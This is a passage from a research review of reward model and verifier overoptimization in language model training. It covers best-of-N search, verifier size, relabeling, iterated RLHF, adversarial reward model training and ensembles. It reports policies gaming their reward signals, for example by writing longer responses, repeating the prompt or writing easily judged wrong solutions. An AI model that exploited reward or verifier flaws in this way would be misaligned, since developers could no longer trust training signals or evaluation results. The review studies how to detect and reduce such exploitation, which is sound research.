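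These were pass/fail verifiers, for which accuracy levels off instead of declining, so there is no onset to measure. For verifiers that give finer scores, less obvious errors could make the onset earlier. In Yano and colleagues' formula, narrowing the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong solutions from 1 to 0.8 moves the crossover from about 260 samples to 35. But if the difference between their standard deviations also shrinks, from 0.30 to 0.24, the crossover stays at about 260. We can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' acceptance rates which of these happens.

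### An earlier peak without more exploitation

A stronger generator can also reach its peak sooner because it finds correct solutions sooner. In the earlier toy case, one solution in 1,000 is wrong but always gets the top score. If 20% of solutions are correct, accuracy peaks at 97.2% with 24 samples. If 50% are correct, it peaks at 98.9% with 9 samples. Beyond a few dozen samples, the two curves are almost identical, and both fall to 90% at about 105 samples. The stronger generator has the earlier onset but is never less accurate. Comparing the generators by onset alone would be misleading here, because both produce the wrong, top-scoring solutions equally often.

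In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested one 1.5B verifier on solutions from generators of 1.5B to 32B parameters. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard high-school math competition. Best-of-N was slightly less accurate than majority voting when there were few samples and much less accurate when there were many. Larger generators also improved best-of-N less than they improved voting.

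The table gives the 32B generator's accuracy with 32 samples per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% |
| Voting weighted by verifier score | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The verifier's scores were still useful, since weighted voting did best.

Best-of-N can fall behind majority voting without any overoptimization, because voting improves when a stronger generator makes the right answer more common. Montgomery and colleagues do report that best-of-N accuracy with the 32B generator leveled off and even fell as N grew. For the smaller generators, however, they give results only at selected values of N, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems. The experiment therefore shows that a small verifier can judge a large generator's solutions poorly, but not that accuracy would have peaked later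 with a smaller generator.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found less overoptimization in larger models. They used three training methods to teach models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The 1B model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to it, and with one of the methods it showed little or none.

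All three methods are forms of direct alignment, which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy π under a reward r and a KL penalty of strength β. If π₀ is the initial policy, the probability of a response y to a prompt x satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

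The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so training can use the policy's probabilities as the reward and adjust them until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. Because the policy and the reward model are the same network, the 6.9B model was both a larger generator and a larger reward model, and we can't tell from the experiment which change helped.

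Direct alignment fixes the ratio of generator size to verifier size at one, so if only that ratio mattered, the onset should have been the same for all three models. The onset differed, but this is only weak evidence against the ratio view, because direct alignment doesn't search against a finished verifier. Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed set of preferences, and the reward changed whenever the policy did. They also found that response length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models, so a larger model may have avoided a simple shortcut that a separate verifier would have had to catch.

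### Verifier quality or the ratio of sizes?

One view is that the onset of overoptimization depends only on the verifier's quality, so a verifier that is safe to search against now would stay equally safe with a larger generator. The other view is that it depends on the ratio of verifier size to generator size, so developers would have to enlarge their verifiers as generators grow to keep overoptimization from starting sooner.

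| Change in size | If verifier quality sets the onset | If the ratio sets the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Generator doubles | No change | Earlier |
| Verifier doubles | Later | Later |
| Both double | Later | No change |

Experiments that enlarge only the verifier can't separate these views, because both predict that a larger verifier delays overoptimization. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment has this limitation, although they describe verifiers by their size relative to the prover. So does *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 7B policy with reward models of 7B to 72B. The policy raised its reward by writing longer responses when trained with the 7B reward model, but response lengths were much more stable with the 72B one. Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of both the generator and the verifier, but only at 100 samples, fewer than the number at which they had found that performance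 peaks.

The experiments that enlarge the generator fit the first view better. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues found a clearly earlier onset with larger policies, though their largest policies were only about five times the size of their smallest. But accuracy on one fixed set of solutions can't define verifier quality, since the same verifier can catch 68% of one generator's errors and 17% of another's. The onset more plausibly depends on how well the verifier ranks the current generator's solutions. Generator size would then matter when it changes the kinds of errors the generator makes, and a much more capable generator could still make the onset earlier.

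The answer may also lie between these two views. Let V and G be the sizes of the verifier and generator, and suppose that overoptimization begins at a number of samples proportional to V^x/G^y. On the first view y = 0, and on the second y = x. If y is between 0 and x, doubling both sizes delays the onset, but by less than doubling the verifier alone would.

To distinguish these cases, researchers could take 1B and 10B generators from one model family, train 1B and 10B verifiers on the same labeled solutions from both generators, and search past the peak with all four pairings. If the ratio sets the onset, the two pairings of equal-sized models should peak at the same N. If verifier quality sets it, the 10B verifier should peak at the same N with either generator, and that N should be larger than the 1B verifier's.

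The comparison should use problems that both generators solve about equally often, because a higher success rate alone can make the peak come earlier. It should also include the decline after the peak, which would show whether one generator produces more incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The best-of-N version would need only one large pool of solutions from each generator, since both verifiers can score the same pools.

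## Does it matter which solutions are labeled, beyond how many?

Labeling more solutions from the original generator improves a verifier mainly on the kinds of solutions that generator often writes. Overoptimization comes from wrong solutions that the verifier scores very highly, and random sampling seldom produces these.

Suppose that one in 100,000 of the generator's solutions has a flaw that makes the verifier rank it above every correct solution. A developer who labels 100,000 random solutions has a 63% chance of finding the flaw. Scoring those solutions with the current verifier first and labeling only the top 100 gives the same chance with a thousandth of the labels.

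This saves only labeling, because both developers have to generate 100,000 solutions. With an answer key, labeling takes almost no effort, but the choice of solutions still matters. One flawed solution among 100 training examples influences the verifier much more than one among 100,000, which hardly affects it.

### Labeling convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their human labelers wrong solutions that the verifier had scored highly. Each such solution must contain at least one step that the verifier misjudged.

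Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing which solutions to label in their smaller experiment, where the large process verifier provided the labels. A small verifier, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labeling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. By comparing trend lines, they estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random. They tested the verifiers by best-of-500 accuracy, so the estimate doesn't show how far the onset of overoptimization moved.

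The largest dataset, with 200 labeled solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The team's best explanation is that 200 is a large share of the 1,000 available, which limits diversity. Labeling such a large share also weakens the selection. The top-scoring solutions are 100 times as likely to be labeled as under random choice when 10 of the 1,000 are chosen, but only five times as likely when 200 are chosen.

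The team also tried retraining the small verifier on all the labels collected so far and using it to choose the next batch. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the final verifiers were no better.

Another way to choose is to label the solutions for which the verifier's predictions are least certain. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a 7B process verifier several output layers and labeled a solution only if the layers' predictions for one of its steps were uncertain or differed from each other. With half the labels, the verifier matched the ProcessBench F1 score of one trained on all 100,000 solutions.

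This rule could easily miss the errors that cause overoptimization. It skips a solution when the layers' average confidence in each step is at least 95% and their scores barely differ. A wrong solution that every layer confidently accepts therefore never gets a label, even though a heavy search would select that kind of solution. ProcessBench contains too few such solutions to reveal the problem.

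### Relabeling the verifier's top picks

Reddy and Karmakar compared these ways of choosing labels in their toy setting, where the verifier's picks were best near N=512 and then got worse. Each task hides a program of four operations, and a candidate program's true score is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the same output as the hidden program.

In each of ten rounds, the verifier scored 512 new programs, and the researchers ran its top 32 to get their true scores, then retrained the verifier with these labels added. The true score of its top-ranked program rose from 0.154 to 0.306. When the verifier was never retrained, the score fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

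The retrained verifier ended with 620 labels and the other with its original 300, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of which solutions were labeled from the effect of how many. Reddy and Karmakar separated the two in a second experiment. They divided the true score of each verifier's picks by that of a perfect verifier's picks, then averaged this ratio over values of N from 1 to 2,048. The average was 0.617 after adding 150 labels on top picks and 0.595 after adding 1,500 labels on random programs.

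That difference alone would be weak evidence, because the two groups differed by more than that with no added labels (0.500 and 0.531), when their ratios should have been the same. The evidence was stronger in the richer space of about ten billion programs, where 300 labels on top picks beat 3,000 random ones in a paired test over 80 tasks. With 3,000 labels each, top picks reached 0.664, the most uncertain programs 0.587 and random programs 0.579. Choosing by uncertainty was barely better than choosing at random, as we would expect if the damaging errors are confident ones.

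The tenfold advantage disappeared on real Python code, where training on 720 labeled top picks reached only 0.147, compared with 0.170 for 720 labeled random programs. One important difference is that the toy experiments train a separate verifier for every task, so each label corrects the same ranking that the search will use. The Python verifier, like most learned verifiers, had to judge problems it had not trained on. Reddy and Karmakar suspect that labels on top picks corrected the scores of similar programs but distorted the ranking of others. They tested and rejected two other explanations, that the verifier was too weak and that its labels covered too narrow a range.

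The toy result is therefore good evidence for how relabeling works, but not for a tenfold reduction in labels when one verifier is shared across problems. Lightman and colleagues' estimate of a 2.6-fold reduction comes from a setting much closer to normal use.

### Replacing the reward model during training

When developers train a policy against a verifier, the solutions that need labels change as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and replacing the reward model during training.

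As described earlier, k equal rounds with a new reward model in each give a score of d(a − b·log(d/k)) over a total distance d. A single reward model would gain d(a − b·log d) over the same distance, so the benefit of replacing it is

b·d·log k.

In the earlier illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.50, the score peaks at 1.36 and falls to 0.83 by d = 5.4. Replacing the reward model halfway to d = 5.4 would raise the score there to 2.72. By comparison, using a larger reward model to lower b to 0.40 raised the peak only to 1.79.

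The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay the same. Each new reward model must therefore be as good on the current policy's responses as the first was on the original policy's, which presumably takes a similar number of new labels each time. The fair comparison would be with a single reward model trained on k times as many labels from the original policy, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

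Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short. As a rough estimate, with these values of a and b, the formula gives any round shorter than d = 0.44 a gain above σ√(2K), the limit for any policy, so at most about 12 rounds fit into a distance of 5.4.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested replacement over four rounds. They trained a 410M policy against 70M reward models, and a 7B gold model provided the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, using responses from the previous round's policy. In the main runs, they then reset the policy to its starting point and trained it against the new reward model.

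The policy's true score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative with the first-round reward model, but stayed positive with a fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest comparisons. Both reward models were trained on the same number of prompts, so this is good evidence that the source of the responses matters. The total labeling budgets still differ, because the policy that wrote the latest responses required three earlier rounds of labels.

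Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the same total number of comparisons from the original policy, so we can't tell how much of this extra benefit came from variety and how much from volume. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

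Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that the policy continues from where it stopped instead of starting over. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies that continued did worst. They overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered. Their average true score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. A new reward model apparently can't be relied on to repair a policy that has already trained too long against the old one.

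### Retraining a verifier of code

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a 1.5B policy to write Python programs for 400 steps, with four kinds of reward. In two of the runs, they retrained the verifier every 25 steps, with new labels for 10% of the policy's recent programs. The true score comes from running each program's tests.

| Source of the reward | Best true score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
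| Verifier that never retrained | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Verifier retrained on a language model's judgments | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Verifier retrained on test results | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results themselves | 0.687 | 0.460 |

Retraining raised the peak only slightly but prevented most of the collapse. The accuracy of the new labels also mattered, since the language model's judgments differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

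The run rewarded with test results had no learned verifier to exploit, yet its score still fell by a third from its peak. Some of the decline in the other runs therefore probably had a cause other than verifier exploitation, such as unstable training. There was only one run of each kind. None retrained the verifier on extra labeled solutions from the original policy, so this experiment also does not separate the effect of which solutions are labeled from the effect of how many.

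Other recent methods train the verifier and the policy together. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed verifier made more errors as the policy changed, while updating both gave better results on all five benchmarks. Moya and colleagues found that a correction based on audits of the verifier reversed a fall in correctness during training.

However, joint training can introduce new failures. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. If some pairs contain two wrong solutions, the model can learn to write empty or obviously wrong ones because they are easy to judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also uses one model for both jobs, and mixes its labels for the policy's latest responses with a fixed set of known labels. The fixed labels don't completely prevent inflated rewards, because an update that improves the policy's reward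 can also make the shared model more lenient.

### Searching for flaws on purpose

Developers can also train a second policy to find a reward model's flaws before the main training begins. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewarded such a policy for responses that the target reward model scored above average but another reward model scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the target's training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process once. The method required no new human labels.

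With the new 8B reward model instead of an ordinary one, a policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. This period extends past the peak. In a separate test with a gold reward model, the best true score improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was a smaller decline afterward. The retrained code verifier showed the same pattern. Both results are less favorable than Gao and colleagues' formula, in which k rounds make the peak k times higher.

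Adding more than about 1,000 of these responses made the final policy worse. The team suspects that the responses were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. The attack stopped working after two rounds, but the reward model may still have flaws that this method could not find.

Similar methods exist for process verifiers. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator learns to corrupt correct steps in ways that the verifier misses. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) inserts a known error into a correct logical argument and makes the later steps follow from it. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in strong generators. Training on the altered arguments improved best-of-8 selection, but the errors come from fixed templates, and eight samples are too few to show when overoptimization begins.

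### Better labels or a larger verifier?

Reddy and Karmakar's experiments in the richer program space allow a rough comparison between relabeling and using a stronger verifier. Besides the simple regression, they tested a verifier that combines many decision trees and uses 359 features of each program. Both started with 600 labels, and relabeling added 384 more over 12 rounds.

| Verifier | Never retrained | Retrained on its top picks |
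|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.180 | 0.312 |
| Decision trees | 0.272 | 0.358 |

Relabeling improved results more than switching from the simple verifier to the stronger one, and doing both worked best. But the verifiers trained with relabeling used 64% more labels, and the results cover different numbers of tasks. In a separate test without relabeling, the stronger verifier's picks kept improving up to 4,096 samples, while the simple verifier's leveled off. A stronger verifier can therefore remove the plateau within that range even when the solutions to label are all chosen at random.

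The best comparison of cost for language models is in *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), which trained verifiers of three sizes to pick the one correct program from a set of two to five. Each verifier writes out its reasoning and a choice, and training rewards correct choices. The training methods differ in whether the verifier learns from judgments it writes during training, and whether it learns from its wrong judgments as well as its right ones. All the verifiers saw the same labeled programs, so the study tests training methods, not which solutions to label.

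The table gives average accuracy on four test sets, with the cost of each training step in parentheses.

| Judgments used in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, right and wrong | 44.4% ($7.81) | 65.1% ($15.10) | 80.5% ($36.99) |
| Fresh, right only | 32.3% ($4.17) | 52.7% ($6.95) | 67.2% ($12.91) |
| Fixed set, right and wrong | 21.1% ($5.95) | 55.9% ($6.40) | 73.9% ($7.09) |

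Fresh judgments and wrong judgments both helped at every size. The gain from fresh judgments looks largest at 1.5B, but the 1.5B verifier trained on a fixed set scored close to random guessing, which would get about 32%. At 14B, fresh judgments added 12.6 points on programs altered to mislead the verifier, but none on sets where the wrong programs passed most of their tests.

For a fixed training budget, using a larger verifier improved accuracy more than using the full method. The 14B verifier trained on a fixed set used less than half as much compute per training step as the 7B verifier trained with the full method, and was 9 points more accurate. It would take more compute to run, which matters if a search uses it to score many solutions. Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured accuracy on small sets of programs, so we can't tell from these results which verifier would resist overoptimization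 longer in a heavy search.

Bukharin and colleagues also used three times as much compute for their method as for ordinary training, 672 GPU-hours in total compared with 224. Training one 8B reward model took 32 GPU-hours, so the extra 448 could have been used to train 14 more or a much larger one. The team did not test a larger reward model with equal compute.

Still, a larger reward model wouldn't necessarily have removed the flaws. According to human judges, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27B reward model, 83% against a 70B model and 79% against a 340B model. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. These models differ in more than size, but even the largest had flaws that a policy could learn to exploit.

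### Ensembles at equal cost

Attacks on one of these reward models rarely worked on another, which suggests that a group of different models could catch many of the flaws. That requires the models to have different flaws. The five reward models in the earlier best-of-N experiment did, but the models in Choudhury's experiment apparently did not.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models is a poor guide to quality on ordinary responses. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 on those responses, compared with −0.70 on responses generated by their attack. Penalizing disagreement throughout training may therefore add noise, even though strong disagreement is a useful warning.

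An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computing to run as one of them, so a fair comparison would be with a single model about five times as large. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* doesn't show which is better, because it compared ensembles with a single model the same size as each member. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing needed by giving one 1.3B reward model three output layers. During reinforcement learning, this model worked about as well as three separate models and reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model.

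Wolf and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing an ensemble with a larger model that takes the same compute to run. Averaging the scores of all the 70M-parameter reward models trained so far worked about as well as using only the latest one, although by the fourth round the average required four models with 280M parameters in total. Switching to 160M reward models improved results across the methods they compared, so here a larger model was a better use of compute than averaging several small ones. Ensembles gained the most from the switch, and by the fourth round ensembles of 160M models did nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.
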